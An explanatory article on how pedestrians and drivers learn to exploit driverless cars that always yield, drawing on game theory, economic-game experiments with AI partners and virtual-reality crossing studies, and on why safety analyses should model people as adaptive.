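# How people learn to exploit cautious machines, and why safety analysis should not treat people as fixed

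## What does it mean to exploit a machine's caution, and what does a safety analysis assume about people?

Many machines that move among people give way whenever a collision is possible, regardless of who has the right of way. Driverless taxis are the most familiar example. People who notice this caution can use it to go first themselves. At an American all-way stop, the driver who arrives first goes first. Riley Rojas, a driver in Austin, Texas, says she goes out of turn when the other car belongs to Waymo, the driverless taxi company that shares a parent with Google. "I know that automatic car is gonna stop," she explained in a TikTok video, which is the subject of InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her*.

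This is one person's account of her own driving, told to an audience. InsideEVs asked her and Waymo for more information and published the story without an answer from either. Despite the headline, nobody else in the article admits to cutting in. The others talk about how the cars drive, and some Reddit users in Austin thought Waymo's cars had become more aggressive. If they are right, the caution Rojas counts on may already be shrinking. We can't tell from her story how common the habit is, but it is useful because she gives her reason, which is a belief about how the machine works.

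Exploiting a machine's caution means gaining time, priority or convenience by relying on the machine to yield, stop or compensate. Such a machine is conflict-avoidant, meaning that it gives way whenever a collision is possible, even to someone with no right of way. A forced stop occurs when a person without priority makes the machine brake or yield by entering its path. The word "exploit" does not imply malice here. A pedestrian with heavy shopping who crosses mid-block because she is sure the approaching car will brake exploits its caution as much as Rojas does.

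### The loop

A single forced stop is a small matter. The concern is that one leads to more, in four steps:

1. The machine yields to someone who had no right to go first.
2. That person gains something, often only a few seconds, and comes to no harm.
3. The person tries it again, or tells others, who try it too.
4. The machine meets more such situations than before, and yields in those as well.

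The third step depends on learning. In the simplest kind, which psychologists call reinforcement, people and animals tend to repeat an action that is followed by a reward. The reward can be small if it comes reliably, and a machine that avoids conflict supplies it every time. A human driver, by contrast, might refuse to give way or might be looking at a phone.

Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans*, build this kind of learning into a model of traffic. They assume that a driver starts to take advantage of a conservative machine only after enough meetings to be sure that it will always act that way. They also assume that people can judge from experience what they gain, but cannot judge the chance of a rare event such as a crash, partly because those who crash may no longer be on the road to learn from it. Both assumptions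 are modelling choices rather than observations, but the second is easy to believe. Each time Rojas goes out of turn and nothing happens, she learns a little more about how much time she saves but almost nothing about the chance of a crash.

The harm can also fall on people other than the one who gains. In the stop-sign example that Zhang and colleagues give, a driver who pushes in delays everyone while they sort out the order of passing, and risks hitting a car that is taking its proper turn.

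People can also learn without trying anything themselves. Someone who has watched Rojas's video, read a news story or heard how engineers program the cars can start at the third step on the first encounter. *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction*, a 2023 paper on merging into traffic, raises the possibility that a reputation for putting safety first could make some drivers "combative" towards autonomous cars. An article in The Conversation, written the year after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona, notes that people stay out of traffic because cars can hurt them. In a city full of cars that never hurt anyone, it says, people on foot might quickly learn that they can walk where they like, which could leave the cars in gridlock. Game theorists would call this a game of chicken in which one player is certain to swerve.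 Both passages are conjecture about drivers and pedestrians who had met few or no such cars.

The machine mostly does not learn while people are learning how it behaves. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The framework assumes that the software will not change its driving behaviour by learning in the vehicle, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones. This is reasonable, because nobody can certify a car that will drive differently next week. But it gives people time to learn the car's habits between software updates, while those habits stay the same.

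### Behaviour that looks similar

Behavioural adaptation is any change in behaviour that follows a change to a vehicle, device or environment and that the designers did not intend. Exploiting a machine's caution is one form, and observers easily confuse it with other forms.

Risk compensation is adaptation in which people take more risk because they feel better protected. For example, a driver might fit better tyres and then take wet bends faster. He gains from this without anyone giving way to him, whereas Rojas gains only if the other car stops. Risk compensation and exploitation can occur together, as when a pedestrian steps out in front of a robotaxi both to save time and because its sensors make her feel safe. But if Waymo's cars stopped yielding out of turn, Rojas would lose her reason for going first, while the driver with the new tyres would carry on as before.

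Reliable automation also makes people less attentive. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that drivers can mistake hands-free systems for self-driving ones, trust them too much and pay less attention to the car and the traffic around it. Such a driver may have no aim and may not notice that anything has changed. Whether this counts as exploitation depends on the driver's intention. Someone who picks up a phone because the car will brake by itself is relying on the machine to compensate for their own convenience, while someone whose mind wanders after an hour of uneventful driving is not using the machine's caution for anything.

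Hostility is a separate case, because people who attack or obstruct a robotaxi out of dislike for it, or for the company behind it, are not trying to get through the junction sooner. Motor1 reported a confrontation in Austin that a bystander described in a caption as people "fighting with a self-driving vehicle".

Some cases fall between these. The Dutch car magazine Autovisie, in *Tesla Cybercab vs. kinderachtige idioot*, described a video of a man who hid behind a lamppost and jumped out in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals. The car braked hard, and when it had picked up speed he did it again. He won no priority and saved no time, so by the definition above he was teasing the car, not exploiting it. Yet he seems to have relied on the same thing as Rojas does, and the car had to make the same kind of emergency stop. The motive makes no difference to a count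 of hard stops, but it matters a good deal for preventing them, because a car that insisted on its turn at stop signs would take away what Rojas gains without making the prank any less fun.

### What a safety analysis does

Before a company sells a driverless car or puts one into service, its engineers have to argue in writing that it is safe enough. According to Bennett Jones, the new UN rules require manufacturers to submit a documented safety case showing that the system presents no unreasonable risk. The core of such a case is a safety analysis.

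Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the safety analysis behind BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The analysts first list hazards, each pairing a traffic situation with something the car might do wrong. In one example, a slower vehicle abruptly enters the lane just ahead and the automated car reacts late or not at all. They then estimate exposure, which is how often a system meets a situation that could lead to harm, for instance from the records of customers' cars. They also estimate the chance that the car does the wrong thing, that a collision follows, and that the collision injures someone. Multiplying exposure by these three chances gives the expected number of injuries from that hazard per hour of driving. If the figure is tiny, the engineers may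 accept it. Otherwise they restrict where and when the system may drive, or require it to handle the situation more reliably.

Because the figures multiply, exposure matters as much as reliability. If drivers cut in twice as often and nothing else changes, expected injuries from cut-ins also double, even though the car drives as well as before.

The estimate of how often the car fails also depends on how people behave. Suppose that a car brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In an illustration with invented numbers, Werling and colleagues take 1,000 representative encounters, in which the first sensor misses nobody, the second misses one pedestrian and the third misses two. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that the car fails to brake is about 1 in 90,000. If pedestrians later step out closer to the bumper than those in the sample did, the sensors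 have less time to detect them, so the sample is no longer representative and the figure no longer applies.

The same framework treats a pedestrian who appears in the lane as a random event, like a brake failure. That is reasonable for a motorway traffic jam, where few people walk. It is less reasonable on a city street, where a pedestrian decides when to step out based partly on what she expects the car to do. BMW's engineers also exclude from the car's record any collision that other people's misconduct causes and the system cannot prevent. This is fair for judging how well the car drives, but less helpful for judging whether the road has become safer, because a driver who expects the car to brake may cut in too closely and cause such a collision. The framework does allow for surprises, since BMW monitors the system in use for traffic that differs from what the analysts modelled, and can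 switch the system off on particular stretches of road.

Exploitation also fits poorly into the industry's hazard categories. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, a 2026 paper on the two main car-safety standards, explains that ISO 26262 covers faults, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a working system is not good enough for the situation or when someone misuses it in a foreseeable way. The Waymo that stops for Rojas has no fault, since it does what its designers wanted. Her behavior might count as foreseeable misuse, although that phrase more naturally describes someone inside the car.

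Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard on severity, exposure and controllability. Severity is how badly people could be hurt. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for hazard analysis with language models, paraphrases the standard's definition of exposure as the probability of encountering a situation "under normal or reasonably foreseeable vehicle use". Controllability is the driver's ability to avoid the harm by reacting in time. Because a driverless car has no driver to react, *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes to widen controllability and count in a car's favour how well people outside it can anticipate its behaviour. That must help most of the time, because people who can tell what a car will do can keep out of its way, but anticipating the car's behaviour is also how Rojas knows she can go first.

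Analysts also have to decide what they will not prepare for, because no car could make progress if it allowed for everything that everyone nearby might physically do. The engineers' association IEEE (2022), introducing its standard 2846, gives the example of drivers, who do not assume at every moment that the car ahead will brake as hard as physics allows, or that each pedestrian on the pavement will jump sideways into the road. Under the standard, developers should consider "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. The standard then places limits on speed, braking, reaction time and other features of how people move. For example, a German regulation allows developers to assume that the vehicle in front slows by at most 10 metres per second every second, roughly the hardest that an ordinary car can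 brake on dry asphalt. IEEE's working group published the standard in April 2022 and has since added guidance on choosing and checking the values.

But how often something happens can change. Few people would jump out from behind a lamppost in front of a car driven by a human, so an analyst could once have reasonably ignored the possibility.

### Three ways to picture a person

Every such rate or limit depends on some assumption about the people around the machine, which may be a mathematical model or a single number in a table.

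A static human model treats people's behaviour as unaffected by the machine's policy or by their experience of it. Suppose a café starts giving away unsold pastries at closing time but still orders stock according to how many customers used to come at each hour. The old counts were accurate, but they describe customers who had no reason to wait until closing. An estimate of how often drivers cut in has the same weakness if it is taken from traffic without robotaxis and applied to traffic with them.

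A safety analysis that treats a human action as a bounded disturbance assumes the action is an unknown input that can take any value within fixed limits. A waiter carrying a full tray through a crowded party makes a similar assumption when he stays an arm's length from every guest. He doesn't need to know who will turn round or why, as long as nobody's arm is longer than he thinks. Engineers treat gusts of wind the same way. The designer sets the limits in advance, as *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) explains, and the controller must then keep the machine safe against the worst disturbance within them.

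This picture protects against a great deal, including people who behave badly on purpose, so long as they stay within the limits, but it also helps produce the caution that people exploit. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, observe that without good models of people, the safest course for designers has been to set rigidly pessimistic limits, and that the resulting machines are often overly conservative even in ordinary encounters. A car that allows for the worst from everybody waits a long time at stop signs.

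An adaptive agent is a person who has goals, learns how the machine behaves and changes behaviour accordingly. A child who learns which grandparent gives in about sweets, and then asks only that one, is adapting in the same way. A record of how often the child asked last year would be a poor guide to this year, because the child has since learned that this grandparent gives in. Bajcsy and Fisac argue for analysing safety as a loop in which the machine's decisions affect what people believe and intend, and so what they do next. On this view, an analyst cannot use records from before the Waymos came to Austin to predict how often Rojas will cut in, because that depends on how the cars have responded each time she tried.

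## Why would a careful person take more risks in front of a machine that always gives way?

Rojas may be an unusually bold driver, but the argument for expecting people to exploit cautious machines applies to anyone who weighs the gain from going first against the chance of getting hurt. A machine that always gives way lowers that chance, so a person can be as careful as before and still step out more often.

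Adam Millard-Ball, then an assistant professor of environmental studies at the University of California, Santa Cruz, made this argument in the paper "Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities", published online in October 2016. He retold it for city planners in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016).

### Chicken at the crossing

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, both may die. Game theorists use the name for any encounter in which each side wants the other to give way and both do worst if neither does. A pedestrian and a car are in this position when they reach a crossing without traffic lights at the same time.

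On most streets today, pedestrians give way to cars even when they have the right of way. Millard-Ball attributes this to pedestrians having far more to lose in a collision, and to the chance that the driver is inattentive or drunk. In TransportXtra's *Self-driving cars will pave way for people-friendly streets, says study*, he adds that a driver might not believe the pedestrian will really step out. Most drivers would brake for someone in the road, but a person at the kerb cannot tell which ones would not, so a few bad drivers make people wait for the others too.

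A driverless car that always obeys the law and never gets drunk or distracted removes this deterrent. Millard-Ball writes that pedestrians "can cross with impunity" as long as the car has room to brake. The manufacturer can hardly restore the deterrent. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, in Maclean's, points out that evidence that a car had detected a pedestrian and hit them anyway would create enormous legal problems for the industry, and that Volvo and Google had already said they would accept liability for their vehicles' collisions.

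Local custom also matters less if every car yields on every corner, because pedestrians no longer need to know the habits of local drivers. In Millard-Ball's model, according to Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles*, stepping out is riskier where pedestrians always wait, which gives them another reason to wait. Drivers are more willing to yield where tourists wander into the road.

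Millard-Ball describes three futures for cities. Under "pedestrian supremacy", people on foot cross where they like, and cars drive slowly through the centre or drop their passengers at its edge. Under a "regulatory response", cities fence off the pavements, remove crosswalks and ticket jaywalkers, so that fines deter people who no longer fear a crash. Michieli and Badia (2018) model the same kind of encounter in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* and also suggest that cities could need new traffic regulations. In the "human driver" future, travellers find driverless cars too slow and go back to driving themselves, because pedestrians still hesitate in front of a human driver. Millard-Ball does not expect any of the three to prevail completely.

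He is fairly cheerful about this. He writes in the paper that, for the passenger, it would be like driving down a street full of "unaccompanied five-year-old children". But he thinks that cyclists could ride safely in the middle of the lane, that parents might let their children play outside, and that planners could build more streets like the Dutch *woonerf*, where people on foot share the roadway with cars. In an interview for The Register's *Self-driving cars doomed to be bullied by pedestrians* (2016), he said that driverless cars would still be viable in cities, but slower, and that streets would be more attractive to pedestrians in exchange.

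Some of what he predicts is also just people using rights the law already gives them. A pedestrian who has priority at a crosswalk but has waited for cars for years isn't forcing a stop when she finally goes first. She still saves time by relying on the machine's caution, but drivers lose only a privilege they never legally had. The cases are harder when she crosses in the middle of the block or Rojas goes out of turn.

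### When crossing pays

Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, illustrate the argument with example payoffs. Waiting is worth −1 to either side because of the lost time, and going first is worth +1. If both go, they crash, which is far worse for both than waiting. The paper's calculated threshold fits a crash payoff of −1,000. In each cell below, the pedestrian's payoff comes first.

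| | Car yields | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian waits** | −1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Pedestrian walks** | +1, −1 | −1,000, −1,000 |

The pedestrian does not know what the car will do, so she weights each outcome by its probability. If the car yields with probability *p*, walking is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1,000) on average. Waiting is worth −1 whatever the car does. Walking is therefore the better choice when

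*p* − 1,000 + 1,000*p* > −1

1,001*p* > 999

*p* > 999/1,001, or about 99.8%.

She should step out only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below about 1 in 500. If one human driver in 100 would fail to stop, walking is worth 0.99 − 10, or about −9, so she waits. If a driverless car fails to stop once in 10,000 times, walking is worth about 0.9, so she goes. She values her life and her time the same in both cases.

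The threshold can also be used to calculate how many human drivers it takes to keep people cautious. Millard-Ball concedes in TransportXtra that behaviour will change only if pedestrians can recognise driverless cars, or if there are "sufficiently few human drivers in the mix". Suppose that people cannot tell the cars apart, that driverless cars always stop, and that human drivers fail to stop once in 50 times. A pedestrian's average risk is then below 0.2% only when fewer than one car in ten has a human driver. On these invented figures, a modest number of human drivers would protect a large fleet of driverless cars from exploitation. But Rojas can recognise a Waymo, so the human drivers around it do not protect it from her.

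### How long it takes to learn

So far the pedestrian has known how often the car yields, but in practice she has to find out. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from Şahin and colleagues.

A person who starts with no idea how these cars behave might treat every rate of yielding, from never to always, as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If she then steps out in front of such a car *n* times and it yields every time, she will put the chance that it yields next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). That is two-thirds after one encounter and 90% after eight, but she needs 499 encounters to pass 999/1,001.

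If a crash means a loss of only 20, as it might when two cars bump at walking pace, the threshold falls to 19/21, or 90.5%, and nine encounters are enough. In general, the number of encounters is roughly half the loss from a crash. Drivers are protected by their cars and often meet the machine at low speed, so they risk less serious harm than pedestrians do. They may therefore learn to exploit the machine much sooner.

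Even 499 encounters may be too few for a pedestrian. If one unit is worth about a second, a serious injury is surely worse than losing 1,000 units. If it is as bad as losing a million, a person who saw five driverless cars a day yield to somebody would need more than 270 years to see enough encounters. A careful person who always waits may get even less evidence, because a car that drives past her while she stands on the pavement doesn't show what it would have done if she had stepped out. If people learned only from personal experience, careful pedestrians might never learn to rely on the cars.

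But people also hear about the cars from others. Suppose someone has heard that engineers program these cars to yield without exception, and she thinks there is an even chance that this is true. If it is false, she has no idea how often the cars yield. Each time a car yields, the rumour becomes more credible, so she needs far fewer encounters to become confident that the cars will yield than if she had never heard it.

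| Cost of a crash | Chance of yielding needed | Encounters needed with no prior idea | Encounters needed if she half believes the rumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.5% | 9 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 499 | 21 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9998% | 499,999 | 706 |

Someone who fully believes the rumour that the machine always gives way can start taking more risks without having encountered one. Rojas's "I know" sounds like this kind of belief. A persuasive video could convince many people at once, without the many encounters that drivers need in Zhang and colleagues' model.

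People can also draw the wrong conclusion from this kind of experience. A car that failed to stop once in every 500 encounters, on average, would still have a better than one-in-three chance of stopping every time in 499 encounters. Many people would have good reason, from what they had seen, to trust a car that was at the edge of being too dangerous.

### Why the cautious player always loses

In the payoff table, a car that never drives on poses no threat that would make pedestrians wait, but the threat needed is very small. If pedestrians knew that the car would drive on, at random, in slightly more than 0.2% of meetings, they would do better to wait every time.

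The table allows each side a single decision, but a real pedestrian and car respond to each other for several seconds and can change speed all the way to the crossing. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, represent this as a series of small games of chicken, which they call sequential chicken. Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles*, turned the model into a board game. Two players start on different arms of a cross-shaped track, ten squares from the centre. On each turn, both secretly choose to move one square or two, then reveal their choices and move together. They cannot stop, steer or signal. Each player wants to get through quickly, but they crash if both reach the centre at the same time.

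The solution works backwards from the centre, where the players' payoffs depend only on who has got through, how long it took and whether they crashed. One step further out, each player has two possible moves, so there are four combinations, each leading to a position that the solver has already valued. These four values form a table like the one above. Solving it gives the value of the current position, which is then used in the tables for positions further out. Solving the tables also gives each player's best strategy from every square.

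When two players have equal stakes and are equally far from the centre, the best strategy is partly random, because a player whose moves were predictable could be exploited. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026), each player's chance of slowing down on a given turn starts small and rises towards one-half as they approach. Once one slows and the other does not, the faster player goes first. One of them almost certainly gives way before they reach the centre, but a small chance of a crash always remains. Fox and colleagues find that this holds when the players can signal their intentions only through their positions.

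If a machine replaces one player, and the other player knows it will always slow down in time, her best choice is to move two squares on every turn. She arrives first and runs no risk, and slowing down would only delay her. Only the machine is delayed, and the next person to arrive has the same reason to go first. Robotics researchers call the result the freezing robot problem, in which a robot is so cautious that it makes little or no progress among people.

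A car that always gives way also loses an advantage that cars normally have. In the model, the side with less to lose in a crash wins more often, which fits Millard-Ball's observation that pedestrians now give way even when they have priority. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, suggest that this advantage may even make it rational for people in a hurry to buy heavy SUVs. They call it unethical to program a car to hit a pedestrian occasionally to deter others, and look instead for milder threats, such as driving uncomfortably close.

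Soni and Fox ran the first test of sequential chicken with a real autonomous vehicle. They asked 27 people to cross 20 times each in front of a small self-driving car, which followed the model and so did not always give way. For safety, the car moved at 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to place one foot on each tile so that they walked slowly too. The chance that a pedestrian had given way rose from about zero at four metres from the collision point to almost one close to it, much as the model predicts. But to fit the data, Soni and Fox had to treat a crash as only as bad as losing three seconds, when they would have expected something like millions of seconds.

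The car's low speed explains part of this, and the safety operator on board explains some more. The operator had to make three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved all said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without one. Earlier tests reviewed by Camara and Fox suggest that people take more risks when they feel safe. When pairs of people walked towards each other in a laboratory, the fitted penalty for a collision was also about three seconds, whereas in virtual reality, where a car could hit them, it was close to infinite. If the penalty people attach to a crash depends this much on how safe they feel, then the amount of experience they need before they start going first does too.

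### What the argument leaves out

People may not play these games as the theory requires. *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* (2023) compares four game-theoretic models and reports, in its full title, that such encounters "are not in line with the Nash equilibrium", the state in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. This is a serious problem for the precise predictions of sequential chicken. It matters less for Millard-Ball's argument, because a pedestrian who meets a car that always yields doesn't have to predict what it will do and only has to notice that she is likely to cross safely.

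The payoffs are also too simple. Şahin and colleagues call the model "too narrow to reflect real-life behavior" because it leaves out the rules and norms of traffic. They add a punishment, weighted by its probability, and a reward for following the rules, which can be as slight as the satisfaction of behaving well. When a car is certain to yield, walking is worth only two units more than waiting, so a little guilt or a disapproving look from a parent with a small child may be enough to keep someone on the pavement. A small fine would do the same if people expected to pay it.

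Yet Şahin and colleagues know of no evidence that the penalty for breaking the rules differs between driverless cars and human drivers. If the penalty is the same, norms reduce jaywalking in general but leave driverless cars as the more tempting target. Their participants did jaywalk more in front of automated vehicles, largely because the risk was lower. Norms can also weaken. The more often people see others push in front of driverless cars, the less reason they have to expect anyone to keep to the rules, and then even two human drivers at an unmarked junction may have to negotiate who goes first.

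A car that always tries to stop will not always succeed, and pedestrians can misjudge when it will. Camara and Fox describe a "trust zone", in which a pedestrian can no longer get out of the car's way but the car can still stop for her. A car two metres wide that travels at 50 km/h, reacts instantly and slows by 10 metres per second each second needs almost 10 metres to stop. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second takes about 1.4 seconds to cross the car's width, and in that time the car would cover 20 metres if it did not brake. Between roughly 10 and 20 metres, she therefore depends entirely on the car to stop. Within 10 metres, it will hit her however well it is programmed. Someone who has seen the car stop hundreds of times from 15 metres has not learned what happens at nine, and might not be able to tell the two distances apart.

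A careful pedestrian may also doubt that the car has detected her, and a car can't yield to someone its sensors miss. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* mentions that people who cannot tell which cars are driverless may wait until they are sure that the car "sees" them. Without a driver's face to look at, they have to judge from how the car moves. According to *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026), pedestrians are more likely to think that a vehicle is yielding, and to start crossing, when it stops farther from the crosswalk. So a cautious car that stops early also removes some of the doubt that might have kept them waiting.

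## Do people exploit cautious machines in experiments?

Millard-Ball's pedestrian steps out because a driverless car is less likely to hit her. But people might also push in front of machines because they feel no qualms about it. Cutting in on a human driver delays and may annoy someone, which many people would rather not do even to a stranger, but an empty robotaxi has nobody in it to annoy. Even if a driverless car were as likely to hit pedestrians as a human driver is, they might still have fewer qualms about stepping in front of it.

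Experimenters can separate fear from qualms by making a machine no more cautious than a person and seeing whether people still treat it worse.

### Games for money

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested this with economic games in *Algorithm exploitation*. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant played one game with either an anonymous person or an AI, and knew which. The AI cooperated exactly as often as people had in the same game, and participants read that its developers wanted it to reason much as humans do.

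One of the games was Chicken, in which both players choose at the same moment whether to give way or go ahead. If both give way, each gets 70 points. If only one does, she gets 20 and the other gets 100. If both go ahead, neither gets anything. A point was worth two cents, so when both went ahead, each earned 40 cents less than if she had given way.

A player who thinks her partner will give way with probability *p* can expect 100*p* points from going ahead and 70*p* + 20(1 − *p*) from giving way, so going ahead earns more whenever *p* is above 40%. People gave way to each other 69% of the time, so going ahead was worth about 69 points on average and giving way about 55. Those who gave way therefore gave up money, on average, out of courtesy or caution. The AI was just as likely to give way, but only 56% of people gave way to it.

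In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by being selfish, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if neither does. The cooperation rate was 49% when people played with another person and 36% when they played with the AI.

The gap was widest in the Trust game, where the players move in turn. The first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second decide. The second can then share, which gives each player 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. Of the second players who got to decide, 75% shared with a person and 34% with the AI. They already knew that their partner had trusted them, so they ran no risk by being selfish. The closest situation in traffic is when the other car has already braked.

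| Game (participants) | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken (204) | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (201) | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Trust, second player (403 in both roles) | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Stag Hunt (205) | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

Participants expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person, and none of the differences in expectation was statistically significant. This suggests that they were not acting selfishly first to protect themselves from a machine they distrusted. Even among those who expected their partner to give way in Chicken, 73% gave way to a person and only 57% to the AI.

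Participants were not simply trying to beat the machine either. In the Stag Hunt, a player whose partner cooperates gets 100 points if she cooperates too. If she doesn't, she gets 50 and her partner gets none. Participants who wanted to outscore the computer could therefore have done so by giving up 50 points. Few did, and participants did not cooperate significantly less with the AI than with people. They exploited the machine when they stood to gain, as Rojas does at her stop signs, and otherwise cooperated with it.

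Guilt may explain more. In another game, with 326 participants, one player could take a risk to be kind to the other, with nothing extra to gain. The other player then chose whether to split the winnings or keep everything. Among those who had received this kindness, 43% split the winnings when their partner was a person and 22% when it was an AI. Those who kept everything felt much less guilty if their partner had been an AI. But Karpus and colleagues asked about guilt only after the game, so the answers don't prove that expecting to feel guilty had held anyone back. Liu (2022), who studies driving behaviour, uses the term "etiquette inequality hypothesis" for the general idea that people don't extend the same manners to a machine because they are well aware it is not a person.

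The evidence for a gap is strongest in the Trust game. If people treated both partners alike, a difference as large as the one in that game would appear by chance about once in six million experiments. For Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the chance is between one in 35 and one in 40, based on a one-sided test, which counts only *less* cooperation with the AI. Under a two-sided test, which counts differences in either direction, both results would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold.

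Karpus and colleagues also repeated two of the games with new descriptions of the AI. They told half of the participants that it earned money for the institution it represented, much as a robotaxi earns money for its company. In the Trust game, people exploited the AI as before. In Chicken, more people gave way than in the original experiment, and the gap shrank. The researchers partly attributed this to a general dislike of risk during the Covid-19 pandemic. The evidence is therefore weakest for Chicken, the game that most resembles a road junction.

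### Does it depend on the country?

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared how 600 people in Japan and 604 Americans, tested earlier, played the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Japanese participants cooperated with people 41% of the time and with the AI 42% of the time. As second players in the Trust game, 66% shared with a person and 56% with the AI. On a scale from 0 to 6, the Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for the Americans who had done so.

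Karpus and colleagues conclude that the exploitation they had seen in the United States is "absent in Japan", but their data don't establish this. The ten-point gap in the Trust game could easily be chance, but it could also be real. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of sharing with the AI runs from a third of the odds of sharing with a person to slightly above them. There is better evidence that Japanese participants exploited the AI *less* than Americans did. That difference is clear in the Trust game and in the two games together, but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma alone.

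In *Philosophy*, a press release from LMU, his university in Munich, Karpus conjectures that driverless taxis might become common in Tokyo long before they do in Berlin, London or New York. That makes sense if guilt is what keeps people from pushing in. But a pedestrian in Tokyo who waits because she is afraid of being hit also has less reason to wait for a car that always stops, however she feels about machines.

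### When the machine can answer back

All of these games last one round, so a player who exploits her partner never has to deal with that partner again. Machines can do better in longer games. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022), partners could propose to cooperate and then keep or break their word over several rounds. When the partner kept its word, about 60% to 80% of participants cooperated, whether the partner was a person or an AI. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a chatbot built on GPT-5.2 and could talk with it before the first round or between rounds. They also cooperated with the AI at a high rate.

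Whether people exploit an AI seems to depend on how it behaves. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) tested AI agents with several kinds of behaviour on 1,152 participants. Only agents designed to be fair won as much cooperation as human partners did, while agents designed purely to cooperate won less. A conflict-avoidant car resembles the purely cooperative agent, because it gives way to someone who has just cut in as readily as to anyone else.

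A one-round game suits encounters between human drivers, who rarely meet the same stranger twice in a large city. It cannot capture Rojas's encounters with Waymos, because every Waymo she meets runs much the same software. She is in effect playing the same opponent repeatedly, and it never penalizes her for her last turn.

The games are also limited as evidence about roads because their stakes are much lower. The threshold for going ahead was 40% in Karpus's version of Chicken, compared with 99.8% for the pedestrian at the crossing. People who stop being considerate to a machine when a mistake costs 40 cents may still hesitate to step in front of a two-tonne vehicle.

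### Delivering pizza in virtual traffic

Şahin and colleagues had 36 people, aged 25 on average, deliver pizza to a customer across a busy one-way street in virtual reality. Participants wore a headset and walked across a large meeting room. One group of cars went past, and a second group arrived after a gap of about three seconds. Participants could step out in front of the second group or wait until it had passed. Each delivery earned one point, or two if it was quick. In some trials, participants could be quick enough only by stepping out.

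The first car of the second group was either automated or driven by a simulated human. The automated car braked as soon as the participant stepped into the road. The human driver stopped only if the participant signalled with a hand gesture and a button press, and even then only half the time. Participants knew that automated cars would always yield and that human drivers might not. The researchers let them experience a fatal crash in training. They also told participants, falsely, that dying in the experiment would end the game and cost them their bonus.

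The researchers used a statistical model to account for the other conditions, and estimated a 73% chance of crossing in front of an automated car and a 26% chance in front of a human-driven one. Participants later said they had crossed in front of automated cars "without hesitation", and one hadn't waited for the blue light that showed the car was braking.

The 26% includes only people who crossed without first getting the driver to stop. If we also count those who signalled, saw the car stop and then crossed, participants crossed in 57% of trials with human drivers and 71% with automated cars. So the gap is nearly 50 percentage points for stepping out without asking and about 14 for crossing at all. The larger gap is more relevant to exploitation, since someone who asks a driver to stop and waits for an answer is not forcing a stop.

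Şahin and colleagues then tested whether people had crossed more because the automated cars were safer or because they were machines. They compared automated cars with human drivers who would stop when asked, so that neither posed a risk. The difference disappeared, with a predicted 71% crossing in front of automated cars and 72% in front of human-driven ones.

This comparison isn't a fair one, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that the lower risk explains everything. The researchers kept 524 of the 860 trials in the first analysis. These were the trials with automated cars, plus the trials with human drivers in which the participant either got the driver to stop and crossed, or waited although the driver would have stopped if asked. The researchers dropped every trial in which a participant had stepped out in front of a human driver without asking. The percentages in the paper imply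 that this removed more than half of the trials with human drivers.

Participants' behavior therefore helped determine which trials counted. A person who signals to a driver has already decided to cross if she can, so it is not surprising that she crosses once the car stops. The boldest crossings were also excluded for human drivers but counted for automated cars. The near-identical percentages suggest that people respond to risk, but the percentages might not have matched under a different rule for choosing trials. In a cleaner experiment, some human drivers would always stop, participants would know which ones, and every trial would count.

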